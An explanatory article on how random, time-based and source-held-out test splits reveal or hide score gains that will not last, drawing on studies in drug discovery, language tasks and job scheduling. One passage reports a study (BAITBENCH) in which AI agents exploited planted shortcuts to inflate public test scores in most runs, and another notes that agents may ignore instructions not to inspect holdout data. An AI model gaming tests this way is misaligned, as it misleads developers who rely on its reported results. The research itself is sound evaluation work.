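# Random, time-based and source-held-out test splits: which one reveals gains that will not last in use

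## How a test score can rise without a lasting benefit

In machine learning, a program called a model is fitted to examples instead of following rules someone wrote by hand. A model can do well on those examples just by storing them, so developers test it on a holdout, which is data they keep out of training and tuning. When they make a change, such as to the model itself or to the prompt and tools of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks step by step), they run the old and new versions on the same holdout. The gain is the new score minus the old score, and developers often use it to decide whether to release the change.

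Anyone who releases a change because it raised a test score is assuming that later users will benefit too. That assumption can be wrong for several different reasons, and whether the holdout reveals the problem depends on which data it contains. Developers mostly choose those data at random, by date, or by holding out whole sources. A source is whatever produced a batch of related data, such as a hospital, a code project or a customer.

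### One year of tickets, three holdouts

A hypothetical company sells software to 12 customers and wants a model to read each support ticket and pick the team to answer it. It has 12 months of tickets, with 100 per customer per month, or 14,400 in all.

A random split sets aside 2,400 tickets for the test and leaves the other 12,000 for training. The test contains tickets from every customer and every month. Nearly every test ticket has similar tickets in the training data, from the same customer and the same week, and quite possibly about the same fault.

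A time-based split at month 10 puts tickets from months 1 to 10 in the training set and those from months 11 and 12 in the test set. The test set again has 2,400 tickets, and all 12 customers appear in both sets.

In a source-held-out split, the model is trained on nine customers' tickets and tested on the 3,600 tickets from the other three. The test tickets span the whole year, so every month in the test also appears in the training data, but the people who wrote the tickets are all new to the model.

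The random test resembles more of last year's work, the time-based test resembles next month's work for the same customers, and the source-held-out test resembles work for a new customer. Medicine uses the same three tests under other names. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) lists internal validation (a held-out set from the same data), temporal validation (a later period in the same health system) and external validation (a different institution).

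### Why a gain may not last

A gain is gamed if it comes from something that raises the test score but does not help in real use, whether or not anybody intended it. Most of the causes below produce gamed gains, but one does not, and for another it depends on who will use the model.

Memorised items are the simplest case. Suppose an outage in month 5 led dozens of people to paste the same error message into a ticket. A random split puts copies in both the training and test sets, so a model that has memorised the message and its label gets every test copy right without learning much about routing. Language models have this problem on a far larger scale because they train on web text that contains published tests or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the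 training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, for reworded versions of test questions. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Developers' usual filters look mostly for matching strings, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the reworded versions. Spiesberger and colleagues credit the AI labs with good-faith efforts to clean their data, but a gain that comes from these versions is still a gamed gain.

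Luck is another cause. If the ticket company tries 30 prompts on the same 2,400 test tickets and keeps the best, the winning score partly reflects luck. Choosing among versions by their scores on a test set fits the choice to the accidents of that set, which is called adaptive overfitting. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured this luck directly on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. They entered the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The 17-point gap is well within the error of about 20 points either way, so anyone who may publish only the better of two results can gain points from error alone. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants added about 50 points, though part of that gain was real because the variants differed in true skill. Singh and colleagues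 also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. They call this kind of selection systematic gaming, but a team that keeps its best prompt with no intent to game the test gets the same sort of inflation.

A model can also learn cues that are specific to one source. If customer 7 writes almost only about billing and its staff all use the same email footer, a model can learn to send anything with that footer to the billing team. As long as customer 7 remains a customer, the footer is useful, and ignoring it would make the product worse. It doesn't help with messages from a thirteenth customer. So whether the gain is gamed depends on how the model will be used. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, make the same point about models whose training and test data come from people with similar expertise. They say this similarity may be fine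 if only such people will use the model, but a flaw if it must serve a wider range of people.

A score gain that depends on information from the future is always gaming, because that information isn't available in real use. For example, the ticket records might contain a "resolved by" field that staff fill in after they close the ticket. A model that uses the field routes old tickets perfectly but new ones no better than before, since the field is empty when a ticket arrives. A random split can also leak future information more subtly, without such a field. The model may train on tickets from late October that name a bug, then be tested on tickets from early October, when nobody had diagnosed it yet.

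Exploiting the grader (the program, model or person that scores an output) is also gaming. If a grader gives longer replies higher scores, padding will raise scores on any set of tickets.

The exception is when a new version does help, but the benefit fades as conditions change. Kopanitsa followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction, while the models and their alarm thresholds stayed the same. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Between validation and the period after the first six months, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78, from 0.80 to 0.75, from 0.84 to 0.82 and from 0.86 to 0.79. Missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available were more closely associated with worsening risk estimates than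 changes in the patients were, but this doesn't establish the cause.

False gains and real gains that fade are hard to tell apart because both lead to worse results later. One of the few attempts to separate them comes from finance. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2013) tracked 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. Portfolios built on them earned 26% less outside the original studies' samples and 58% less after publication. Data mining, in which researchers find patterns only because they tried many, could explain at most 26 points of the decline. The paper attributes the other 32 points to investors who learned of the patterns and traded on them. If that is right, more than half of the decline after publication came from real patterns fading.

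### Leakage and how common it is

Several of these causes are forms of leakage, in which the model has information during testing that it would not have in real use. The standard catalogue is Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). They collected 22 reviews that each found errors in published machine-learning work, covering 17 scientific fields and 294 affected papers. They call this count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had 648 papers from 30 fields when they last updated its table, in May 2024. In AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they guess that the true number is vastly higher.

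These counts can't be used as a rate for science as a whole, because reviewers tend to look where they expect problems. Within individual reviews, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to all 17 in a satellite imaging review.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types in three groups. The examples here come from their paper and from the running list.

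| Group | Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separate | No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data | All 15 papers in a review of family-relations research |
| | Joint pre-processing | They fill gaps or multiply rare cases before splitting the data | A civil-war study that filled in missing values for both sets together |
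| | Joint feature selection | They pick the most useful inputs with the test rows included | 23 of 41 papers in a genomics review |
| | Duplicates | Copies of one record land on both sides | A toxicology study |
| Illegitimate features | (no subtypes) | An input stands in for the answer | Use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure |
| Test data not from the population of interest | Temporal leakage | Test data predate some of the training data | 11 of 58 papers in a software-engineering review |
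| | Non-independence | Related records land on both sides | Tissue samples from one patient in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | The test cases are unrepresentative | An autism study that left out borderline cases |

Apicella and colleagues object that the last row isn't leakage, because an unrepresentative test set biases the result without passing information to the model. They raise the same objection to other taxonomies that count repeated testing on one set as leakage. The objection seems right, and adaptive overfitting is better kept separate from leakage because it needs a different remedy. A team can block every path from the test data to training and still mislead itself by trying 30 prompts on the same test set. It would need fresh test data to fix that.

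### The cause must be missing from the test data

A split can reveal that a gain will not last only if the cause of the gain is present in the tuning data and absent from the test data. Tuning data here means everything that shaped the new version, including any scores the developers used to pick it. If the cause is also present in the test data, it raises the new version's score there just as it did in development, and the gain looks sound.

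Under this rule, different splits expose different problems at the ticket company. Customer 7's footer still appears in months 11 and 12, so neither the random nor the time-based split exposes a gain that rests on it. Holding out customers does, because the footer of a customer in the training data never appears in the test. If all 12 customers pasted the outage message in month 5, the three held-out customers' tickets contain it too, and only the time-based split excludes it, because its test tickets come from later months. A prompt that scored well by luck loses that advantage on any fresh set of tickets, even a random one. The "resolved by" field is in every closed ticket from every customer and month, so none of the three splits exposes a gain that rests on it, and finding the problem requires knowing when staff fill in the field.

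Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, turned the same logic into an experiment. They gave AI agents three invented prediction tasks and told them to raise their score on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that worked on the public test and that the researchers had removed from a hidden one. In the first task many rows come from the same entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

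y = β·x + b + noise

where x stands for the known features of a row, β for weights that a model can learn, and b for an offset that belongs to the entity and that the features don't reveal. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can average an entity's training rows and read off b. The hidden test has new entities, and the trick fails. Another task plants near-copies of the public test rows in the training data. In the remaining one the labels are coin flips, so honest accuracy is 50% and any steady score above that comes from fitting the public labels. These are source cues, memorised items and luck, each with its cause under the experimenters' control.

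Two language models acted as judges and classed 57.1% of the runs as exploiting the shortcut: 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. On the two tasks that require a numerical answer, the typical error was higher on the hidden test than on the public one by a median of 1.005 in the exploiting runs and 0.012 in the others. This gap is calculated without the judges' verdicts, but the judges could see the hidden scores, so their verdicts were bound to agree with it to some extent.

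It is easy to test a model on the same source it was trained on without noticing. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, in half at random and trained Olmo 3 on exact and reworded copies of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. Accuracy on a related test, TrueDetective, stayed flat, and most other controls didn't improve either, so the gain on the unseen half, which most people would take as proof of better reasoning, seems specific to MuSR. Because both halves came from the same benchmark, only a test from outside it could reveal this. The evidence is limited, though, because Olmo 3 gets 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, and a model that close to chance might not show a real improvement even if it had one.

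### Compare gains, because scores fall for other reasons

Suppose the company's old version routes 80% of tickets correctly on the random split and 70% on the three held-out customers, and the new version routes 85% and 75%, with both versions trained afresh for each split. The new version is five points better on both splits, so the whole gain survived. Both versions score ten points lower on the held-out customers because new customers are harder, but someone who looks only at the new version may take that drop as a sign that the improvement wasn't real. If the new version had scored 85% and 70%, its surviving share (the gain on the held-out customers divided by the gain on the random split) would be zero.

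In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipes as closely as they could, and ran a decade's worth of models on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower than on the original test set for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. Adaptive overfitting was the obvious explanation to suspect, because researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the old test sets for almost ten years.

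Recht and colleagues divided the drop in scores between the old and new test sets into three parts. The adaptivity gap is what repeated tuning on the old test set adds to the score. The distribution gap is the part caused by the difference between the old and new populations of images. The rest is sampling error, which was too small to matter with test sets of that size. Separating the first two gaps requires comparing many models. Later models had been tuned more, so they should have lost more if tuning caused the drop, but they lost less. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. On the old CIFAR-10 test, an early neural network scored 88.5% and the best model 98.4%, a gain of 9.9 points. On the new test they scored 77.5% and 95.5%, a gain of 18 points. The progress was real even though every score dropped,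 and Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images.

The opposite happened in civil war prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers that came with complete code and data and found leakage in four, which were also the only four that reported complex models beating logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After correction, the complex models' lead in AUC (the same measure as AUROC) shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in one paper and disappeared in the other three. Leakage had affected logistic regression too, but the more flexible models benefited more from it, which produced a false gain.

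According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the ranking of image models carries over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures do not. Rankings of language models carry over less reliably, since a worse model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. The size of a gain also depends partly on how hard the test is. A model at 98% can gain only two more points, which may partly explain why progress on CIFAR-10 looked larger on the harder test.

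## Choosing the split: studies that compared them

Whoever chooses the holdout should first write down what will be new when people use the model. Sometimes only the individual cases will be new, but often the dates, the sources or both will be new too. The test data should be new in the same ways and, as far as possible, in no others. When the ticket company tests on later tickets from its 12 current customers, it should leave those customers' earlier tickets in the training data, because the model will have them in use. If it expects to sign a thirteenth customer next spring, it needs to test on later tickets from customers it kept out of training.

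A random split is the right choice for some jobs. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) used readings taken every second aboard a Canadian coast guard ship. A random split of such data puts the readings from just before and just after almost every test reading into the training set, so the score measures how well a model fills in values between known readings. That is the right measure for repairing gaps in the log of a past voyage, but not for planning the next voyage. The ranking of the study's two families of models reversed when the data were split by date.

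*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of tests for systems that suggest films or products, distinguishes between splitting all users' data at one date and splitting each user's history at its own point. Separate splits keep each user's training data earlier than that user's test data, but one user's training data can still be more recent than another's test data. A model may therefore learn about a new hit film and then be tested on data from before its release.

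| What is new in use | Split | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cases | Random, with copies of a case kept on one side | Gaps in the log of a past voyage |
| Dates | Time-based, with one cut for everybody | Next month's tickets from current customers |
| Sources | Source-held-out | Last year's backlog from a customer who has just joined |
| Dates and sources | Train on early data from some sources, test on later data from others | A thirteenth customer next spring, or a hospital that will install the model next year |
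| Kinds of item | Hold out whole groups of similar items, and use later ones if dates exist | A drug project that moves to a new family of molecules |

Taking the hardest split available is not a reliable shortcut, because a split can be much harder than real use and may hide the benefit of a useful change. Some splits that look hard are also easier than real use, so a gain that holds on them may still not last.

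### Random, class and time splits in drug discovery

Much of the evidence comes from drug discovery, where models predict from a molecule's structure how strongly it will act on a target such as a protein. Chemists who find a promising molecule make many close variants of it. A random split puts some of these variants in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can do well just because the test molecules resemble ones it was trained on.

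Sheridan (2013) compared test sets chosen at random, by date, and by leaving out whole classes of related molecules. Sheridan judged each method by how close its R², a measure of how closely predicted and measured activity agree, came to the R² of true prospective prediction. Random selection gave an R² that was too high, leaving out classes gave one that was too low, and selection by date came closest. Sheridan advised using a time-based split in addition to a random one.

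Most later comparisons in this field lack that yardstick and use a time-based split as a stand-in. In *SIMPD*, Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023) did this with 138 datasets from finished or abandoned projects at the drug company Novartis. Each dataset held between 335 and 6,585 compounds, and the projects lasted 5.7 years on average. For the time-based split, they trained a model on the earliest 80% of a project's compounds and tested it on the rest. They also made ten random splits of each dataset and a "neighbor" split, which is meant to be harsh because it trains on compounds with many similar compounds in the dataset and tests on those with few.

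The results generally agreed with Sheridan's. Random splits gave a higher AUC than the time-based split, and neighbor splits gave a lower one. But in some projects the neighbor split also gave too high an AUC, including projects where the model predicted later compounds fairly well (an AUC above 0.65 or 0.70).

A likely reason is that the isolated compounds in the neighbor split's test set differ from the training compounds in other ways than later compounds do. Chemists design later compounds using what they learned from earlier ones. The later compounds tend to be larger and more polar, and in 88% of the datasets they scored as harder to synthesise than the earlier ones. The isolated compounds, however, tended to be easier to synthesise than the training compounds.

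Landrum and colleagues say that the order in which compounds were designed matters in a time-based split, not time itself. They left out routine measurements that a company runs on compounds from all its projects, such as solubility, because these show no strong trend over time and a random split suits them better.

Public datasets seldom record the order in which chemists made the compounds. The SIMPD algorithm tries to compensate by searching for a test set that differs from its training set in the same ways that late Novartis compounds differed from early ones. On the Novartis data, SIMPD splits generally gave scores closer to those from time-based splits than random splits did, though still too high. Averaging the scores from random and neighbor splits also came closer, but Landrum and colleagues dropped that idea because they saw no statistical justification for it.

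A more common substitute is the scaffold split, which holds out molecules according to their core structure. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that two very similar molecules can have different cores, so some easy cases remain in the test set. The survey cites work on 60 cancer cell datasets in which scaffold splits gave clearly higher scores than splits based on clusters of similar molecules.

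### Publication dates in a public database

ChEMBL, a public database of measured effects of molecules on biological targets, records when results were published. Lenselink, ten Dijke and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond the hype*, tested a range of methods on it, first with a random 70/30 split and then with a time-based split that trained on publications from before 2013 and tested on later ones. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Its average over the methods fell from 0.49 under the random split to 0.18 under the time-based one. A second measure, of how well a method ranks active molecules at the top of its list, fell from 0.85 to 0.66.

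To judge gains rather than falls in scores, a reader has to compare the methods with each other. The neural network that did best on the later publications had an MCC of 0.27 there and 0.55 under the random split. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, had 0.22 and 0.50. The network's lead was 0.05 both times, even though both scores roughly halved, but the margin of error on each score is about 0.07, so this is only a rough reading. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, led the support vector machine by 0.10 under the random split but fell behind it on the later publications.

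Almendra and Falcao (2026), in *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, asked whether scores fall so far in ChEMBL because of the dates or merely because the training set lacks close relatives of the test compounds. For each of 14 protein targets, they trained on a random 80% of compounds and tested on the rest, then removed every test compound that was too similar to a training compound. To check that test set size alone didn't matter, they also removed test compounds at random until the set was equally small. Separately, they trained on earlier publications and tested on later ones.

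The average MCC was 0.72 on the random test set and 0.73 on the smaller random one. Without close relatives it was 0.48. On later publications it was 0.19, and removing close relatives from those too lowered it only slightly, to 0.15. Almendra and Falcao conclude that new structures alone don't account for the loss over time.

Their similarity figures leave some room for doubt about that. On a scale where 1 means an identical structural fingerprint, the typical test compound's closest match in the training set scored 0.75 in the random split, 0.47 after the filter and 0.29 in the split by year. The filtered test compounds were therefore still much more similar to the training set than those from later publications, and a stricter filter might have closed more of the gap.

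Landrum and colleagues point out that papers in ChEMBL often come from different research groups, so later compounds do not follow from earlier ones as they do within one company's project. A split by publication year therefore probably also holds out some laboratories and whole lines of research. That would make it a severe test for a chemist using the model within one project, but a fair one for someone who wants to apply it to newly published compounds in general.

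### Estimating a score and choosing a version

Most of these comparisons measured how much a split inflates scores, which is useful for estimating how well a model will do. The split that gives the best estimate may be no better than the others for predicting whether a new version will outperform the old one, which is what someone deciding whether to release it needs to know.

The clearest evidence comes from Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026), *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*. They used 15 datasets from the drug company Merck, each with a fixed set of compounds that were tested later. They set those compounds aside, divided the earlier ones into training and test sets by 15 different methods, and compared the score on each test set with the score on the later compounds. This study also uses a time-based split to represent real use, which they call a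 strong assumption.

The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts compounds in exactly the right order. The worst method overestimated the later score by about 0.22. It spreads the training set evenly over the range of structures and activities, which leaves the easy in-between cases for the test. Holding out whole clusters of similar compounds overestimated the later score by only about 0.02, a better result than Sheridan's for leaving out classes. Group size may explain some of the difference, because Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira always made ten clusters, which they describe as very coarse for the largest datasets.

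They then tuned five kinds of model and checked how often using each split led to picking the one that did best on the later compounds. The order of the splits roughly reversed. The method with the most inflated scores was among the best for choosing a model, and the most accurate cluster method came last, although none of the differences was statistically significant. They argue that an easy test raises every model's score by a similar amount, so the better model still scores higher.

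This is only partly reassuring, because the five candidates were ordinary methods with ordinary tuning, and nobody had built one around a quirk of the test data. If an easy test raises one version's score more than another's, as it did for the complex models in the civil war studies, choosing by that test will lead to the wrong version.

Two other recent chemistry studies examined how the choice of split affected comparisons between methods as well as scores. In *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026), the baseline model's AUROC on an HIV dataset fell from 0.854 to 0.832 when a scaffold split replaced a random one, but the ranking of strategies for selecting compounds stayed almost the same. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) measured the effect of adding information about a molecule's three-dimensional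 shape to a model that had used only a two-dimensional fingerprint of its structure. On ESOL, a dataset of solubility in water, this cut the typical error from 1.083 to 0.991 under a random split and from 1.492 to 1.315 under a scaffold split.

Both scores were worse under the scaffold split, but the gain rose from 0.092 to 0.177, a surviving share of about 1.9. That makes sense if shape helps most when the training data contains no near-identical molecule. These numbers are uncertain because they average only three runs. In the same three-run comparison on another dataset, FreeSolv, the change increased errors by 18% under random splits and 2% under scaffold splits. However, the study's main test on FreeSolv, which used ten runs on scaffold splits, showed a 13.5% improvement.

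### Language tasks and newly collected samples

Researchers don't need a time-based split as a yardstick if they can collect fresh data. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) used fresh data, or something close to it, for seven language tasks, including labelling parts of speech, writing headlines and predicting emojis. It compared the new samples with four kinds of split: the standard one published with the dataset (if there was one), random ones, one that trains on short sentences and tests on long ones, and an "adversarial" one that uses an approximate search to make the test set as different as possible from the training set.

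The type of new sample varied by task. For headlines, emojis and news classification, it was the latest part of the same dataset, so the standard of comparison was itself a time-based split. For parts of speech, the model had trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and the new sample came from the Xinhua news agency, which tests a new source. Søgaard and colleagues say that in every case the new text was similar enough to the old that a user would expect a decent model to work on it.

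Random splits were too optimistic on all seven tasks. The gap was largest on a task where the model has to detect that two neighbouring words have been swapped. The model made 81% fewer errors than guessing under random splits, but only 45% fewer on sentences from other books. The harsher splits were often too optimistic as well. Testing on longer sentences than any in training still gave better results than the new samples on five of the seven tasks, and the adversarial split did so on four. On the swapped-word task, the reduction in errors was 71% under the adversarial split, still far above the 45% on new text. On the emoji task, the adversarial split was too pessimistic and made the model look worse than guessing when it was somewhat better.

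Søgaard and colleagues also found a false gain. Their part-of-speech model had an extra layer that chooses the labels for a sentence jointly instead of one word at a time. With the layer, the score under random splits rose from 0.952 to 0.962. On the Xinhua text it fell from 0.930 to 0.927, a small but statistically significant loss, so the surviving share was about −0.3. The layer may have learned label sequences typical of one newspaper's style, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

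They recommend collecting several independent test sets, or using several biased splits if that is too expensive. On average across the tasks, the adversarial splits gave results closer to those on new samples than the random splits did. That average is of limited use to someone with a single task, because the adversarial splits were far too lenient on one task and far too severe on another.

### Later dates and unseen users

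Two recent studies compared random and time-based splits with one that holds out users. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027) used how something has spread so far to predict how much further it will spread. Their data covered Twitter hashtags, posts on the Chinese network Weibo, citations of physics papers, and product promotions on the shopping site Taobao.

Their random split assigns whole items, such as a hashtag with its full history, to training or test by chance. Their time-based split divides the calendar into four equal windows. The model trains on activity in the first window to predict the spread in the second. Developers then tune it by using the second window to predict the third, and test it by using the third to predict the fourth. The strictest split keeps those windows and also allows no user to appear in both the training and the test data.

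In the time-based split, the training and test data contain the same items, and on three of the four datasets they also share more users than in the random split. Peng and colleagues rightly defend this overlap, although the random split would look better if overlap were the only criterion. A post that was popular yesterday is often still spreading today, and whoever makes the forecast will know its history, so removing it from the test would remove much of the real task. For the same reason, they treat the split with unseen users as a stress test and not as the default.

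On the physics citations, the seven models' errors were between 38% and 151% higher under the time-based split than under the random one, and the best model was now one that Peng and colleagues had built. They call the difference inflation. Part of it may reflect a change of task, because the models predict how much an item grows after a fixed age under the random split, and how much it grows in a given stretch of the calendar under the time-based one. On Twitter, however, six of the seven models had lower errors under the time-based split than under the random one. On Taobao, six of seven did better still when all the users were new. These scores alone don't show which split was the most demanding.

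In *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, Shafin and Ahmed (2026) predicted how long computing jobs would run, using data on 347,611 jobs from a shared grid in France. They gave the models only the information available to the scheduler when somebody submits a job. They tested the models separately on random jobs, the latest 20% of jobs, jobs from unseen users and jobs that ran unseen programs. Different models did best in different tests.

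| Test jobs | Best R² (1 is perfect, 0 is always guessing the average) | That model's average error, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.700 | 7,417 |
| Latest 20% | 0.239 | 27,019 |
| Unseen users | 0.133 | 23,747 |
| Unseen programs | 0.207 | 17,680 |

Random testing looks far too easy by both R² and average error, but the two measures rank the three harder tests differently. The test on the latest jobs was the easiest of the three by R² and the hardest by average error. One reason is that R² depends on how much the runtimes vary within each test set, so the same error in seconds can give quite different R² values.

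Shafin and Ahmed also tried a simple rule that predicts a job's runtime from a running average of the same user's earlier jobs. Its R² was 0.638 under a random split and −0.157 on the latest jobs, which is worse than always predicting the average runtime. Some of this drop comes from how the test works. The running averages could include only jobs from the training set. Under the random split, these included most of a user's jobs right up to the moment of the prediction, but under the time-based split they stopped at the cut, so the averages went out of date. A scheduler in use could update the averages as jobs finish each day. The rule's true performance is probably somewhere between the two scores, because the random split overstated it by including the runtimes of earlier jobs that might still have been running when the prediction was made.

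A model that scores low on the time-based split can still be useful. In a simplified simulation with one server, Shafin and Ahmed used the model with the R² of 0.239 to order the latest 69,523 jobs by predicted runtime, shortest first. The average wait was 51% shorter than when jobs ran in order of arrival. Perfect knowledge of the runtimes would have shortened it by 76%. These results come from a single grid, and the simulation leaves out many constraints that a real scheduler has.

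### When the model changes the data

Kearnes (2020), in *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective*, argues that a time-based split shows how a model will perform only if nobody ever uses the model to make decisions. This objection applies even when the dates are right and nothing leaks. By contrast, Landrum and colleagues write that such a split tests models in the way people intend to use them, and *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) treats it as a proxy for performance under real-world conditions.

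The argument is that in a drug project, a time-based split tests a new model on compounds that chemists chose with the help of their existing models. But the new model is meant to change those choices. Once chemists follow its advice, they will make some compounds they would otherwise have passed over and skip others, so the test set will be less like the compounds the model is used on.

This affects gains as well as scores. If the new version's real advantage is that it finds good compounds the old process would have ignored, the test can't show it, because nobody made those compounds and the past data has no measurements of them. The test can also overstate a gain, because a version may do well on the compounds that careful chemists had already selected and badly on the strange ones it would select.

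Kearnes's remedy is a prospective test, in which the model helps choose the next compounds and the laboratory then measures them. This tests the whole selection process, including the chemists, the filters and the cost of materials, so it can be hard to tell how much of the result is due to the model. Different chemists pick different compounds from the same list, and one chemist's preferences change over time. Kearnes therefore suggests starting the old and new processes from the same point and having the same chemist select from both models' predictions.

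The objection matters more when the model has more influence. A program that sets a ship's speed changes the next voyage, while one that only reports fuel consumption does not. Shafin and Ahmed's simulation changes only the order of the jobs, but people on a real grid might start breaking up long jobs once they notice that short ones go first. At the ticket company, the correct label for a ticket is the team that answered it. Once the model routes the tickets, a team may answer some of them only because the model sent them there, and the model's choices for those tickets will count as correct in next year's test data.

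Kearnes accepts that prospective tests are too expensive to require for every model. Tests on past data, including those that use time-based splits, are still useful for comparing many designs cheaply, finding out which settings matter, and checking a model before anyone pays for laboratory work.

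## Random splits: what they catch and how repeated use weakens them

A random holdout takes minutes to draw. Most problems with it arise because nobody removed duplicate items before the draw, or because a team has since used the same test items hundreds of times.

### Building a random holdout

Before the ticket company draws its 2,400 test tickets, it first has to deal with copies such as the pasted outage message. Exact copies are easy to find once a script strips out names, dates and ticket numbers. Near-copies take more work. The company needs a measure of similarity, such as the share of short word sequences two tickets have in common, and a cut-off above which two tickets count as copies. Somebody has to read pairs near the cut-off to decide where to set it. Reworded copies will often go undetected, as most did in the tests on Olmo 3's training data.

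The simplest remedy is to keep one ticket from each group of copies and delete the rest. But if outages are a normal part of the job, deleting copies makes the test less like real work. It may then be better to keep all the copies and put each group entirely on one side of the split.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of skipping this step by planting copies of test rows in the training data of about 2,000 datasets. The copies raised AUC (how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones) for all six types of model, and generally most for decision trees grown without limits, which can store every row they train on. AUC rose by 0.011 more for these trees than for logistic regression when the rate of copying was 5%, and by 0.064 more when it was 30%. A team that replaces a simple model with a flexible one can therefore see a gain that comes entirely from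 copies.

A script should pick the test items at random once and save their identifiers. A team that redraws after a disappointing result is selecting for a lucky split. The data usually need three parts: a training set, a validation set for everyday comparisons between versions, and a holdout for the few decisions that matter. The team should also choose its measure of success in advance. When Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets using six common measures, the winner depended on the measure in 31% of them.

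After that, the team has to keep people and programs away from the holdout. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, gives contestants all the test items without labels. It shows scores on some of the items during the contest and reveals scores on the rest, which decide the winner, only at the end. A company can do something similar by storing the labels where developers can't read them, returning one overall score per request and logging the requests. An AI agent needs the same barrier, because it can easily ignore an instruction not to look. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth (a different Roth) and Wu (2026) kept validation examples out of their agents' workspace, so the agents could use them only through a program that returned a score.

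The score on a random holdout estimates how well a model does on the whole pool, and a bigger holdout makes the estimate more precise. With the copies removed, gains from memorised tickets or a lucky prompt disappear. But a random sample reproduces whatever is common in the pool, including customer 7's footer and the "resolved by" field, so the score can still mislead, and a holdout ten times bigger would only measure the same misleading score more precisely.

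### How much luck adds to the best of N versions

Suppose a team tries N versions that are all equally good. Each has a true accuracy p, and its score on n test items is p plus some error. The typical size of that error, called the standard error, is

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 items and a true accuracy of 80%, s is about 1.8 points. (It is larger if the test items are related to each other.)

Each version's error is roughly s·Z, where Z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top scorer's error is s·M, where M is the largest of the N values of Z. *upper and lower tails gaussian maxima* (2017) gives a short proof of how large M can be on average. Writing E for an average, for any positive number λ,

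exp(λ·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ E[exp(λZ₁)] + … + E[exp(λZ_N)] = N·exp(λ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). So on average, the winner looks better than it is by at most about s·√(2 ln N).

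| Versions tried | Upper limit, in standard errors | Exact average, in standard errors | Upper limit on 500 items | Exact average on 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 3.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 5.4 points | 4.5 points |

The simple formula is 39% too high for ten versions and 21% too high for 100, compared with the exact averages, which are half the expected ranges in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer formula, (0.2069·ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which yields 1.54 for ten versions and 2.50 for 100. If all 30 of the ticket company's prompts were 80% accurate, the best one on 2,400 tickets would look about 1.7 points better than it is, by this closer formula.

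On a 500-item test, trying 100 versions instead of ten inflates the best score by less than two additional points. The size of the test matters more than the number of versions, but halving the inflation takes four times as many items.

Real versions usually share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose all versions are 80% accurate and, for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 8% of items. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.75, and the winner's advantage is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half. The best of ten would look 1.4 points too good instead of 2.8. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are so alike that a test set stays useful for longer.

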